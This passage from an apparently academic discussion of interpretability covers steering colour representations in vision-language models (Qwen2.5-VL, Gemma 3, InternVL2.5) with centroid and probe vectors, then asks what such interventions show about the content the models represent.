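| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
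| Adjusted probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |

The centroid vectors worked in all three models, although the photographs contained shading and shades of colour that the computer-made pictures lacked. The probe vectors mostly failed in two of the models. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the classifiers learned shortcuts, which are directions that separate the training pictures but that the model doesn't use.

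This is plausible, but a failed trial is weak evidence that the model ignores the property the probe detects. The formula moves an activation only as far as its reading along *v*ᴬ, so an activation with a small reading changes little, even if the model is sensitive to that direction.

### Whether steering finds what the network normally uses

Joshi and colleagues separate three kinds of causal claim. A correlation between activations and answers shows that an analyst can decode something. An intervention shows that changing the activations changes the answers under the tested conditions. A counterfactual claim is about what the network would have answered for a particular picture if its activations had been different. They warn that an intervention can succeed even if the researcher hasn't found the mechanism behind the behaviour.

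In the toy network, suppose a third unit *u* has an activation of 0 for every photograph, and the score is now 2*p* + 0*q* + 5*u*. Setting *u* to 1 raises the score by 5, but *u* never affects the score unless an analyst changes it. The network therefore doesn't normally use *u*, just as it doesn't use *q*, although *q* is decodable.

Savietto and colleagues' method gives a partial reply. An idle unit has the same average activation for every colour, so subtracting the overall average removes it from a centroid vector, leaving only differences that colours normally make. But some of those differences may have no effect on later layers, and the model may also represent colour along other directions. To check whether the model depends on the red direction, an analyst would have to remove the red vector without adding another colour's vector and see whether the model could still name red. Replacing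 the red vector with the blue one shows that the blue vector can produce the answer "blue", but it does not show that the model needs the red vector to recognise red.

Another test by Savietto and colleagues comes closer to Harding's requirement that other information stay the same. They steered one coloured shape into another in computer-generated scenes with several objects. A trial succeeded if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object correctly. Steering with centroid vectors succeeded in 78.1 per cent of trials for Qwen2.5-VL, 75.3 per cent for Gemma 3 and 35.9 per cent for InternVL2.5. InternVL2.5's high success rate for colour alone therefore doesn't mean that steering can cleanly replace a whole object in that model.

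One could also object that success is judged by human colour words. If a direction stood for a range from deep orange to crimson, steering the model's representation of a blue flower towards it might make the model answer "red", and the trial would succeed even though the English word covers a different range. A direction might even only make the model more likely to say a particular word.

The answer changes no matter who scores it, so this objection is more about how to label the effect than whether it exists. Savietto and colleagues also altered the image encoder's output before the language model processed it, which is some evidence against the idea that the direction only produces a word. A better test would use questions that can be answered without colour words. A researcher could steer the colour of one square in a lettered row and ask which letter marks the square that matches another,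 or steer a tomato from red to green and ask whether it is ripe. If these answers changed appropriately, the direction would affect more than the choice of a colour name.

### The contents that remain

The centroid vectors are unlikely to represent two of the four possible contents, the written word "red" and typically red objects. The pictures used to compute them contained only coloured shapes, with no writing and no objects with a typical colour, such as strawberries, so nothing in the pictures would have distinguished a direction for either content. The direction could still represent visible red, or it could mainly prepare the answer "red".

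"Visible red" could still mean either reddish pixel values or red surfaces. The computer-made pictures used one fixed pixel value for each colour, and the photographs weren't chosen to separate the two meanings. To separate them, a researcher could photograph the grey card under a red lamp and ask the model what colour the card is and what colour the light is. If removing the red direction changed only the answer about the light, the direction would be unlikely to represent red surfaces.

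The constancy networks' answers may be about surface colour, or about how an object's colour compares with the colours around it. They don't simply follow the light from the object, since the networks identified surfaces under lights that were not used in training. Lighting an object differently from the rest of the room distinguishes the two possibilities. The networks' choices in that case are errors if their answers are about surface colour, but may be correct if they are about the comparison. The training targets were surface colours, so a teleosemantic theory would favour calling the choices errors.
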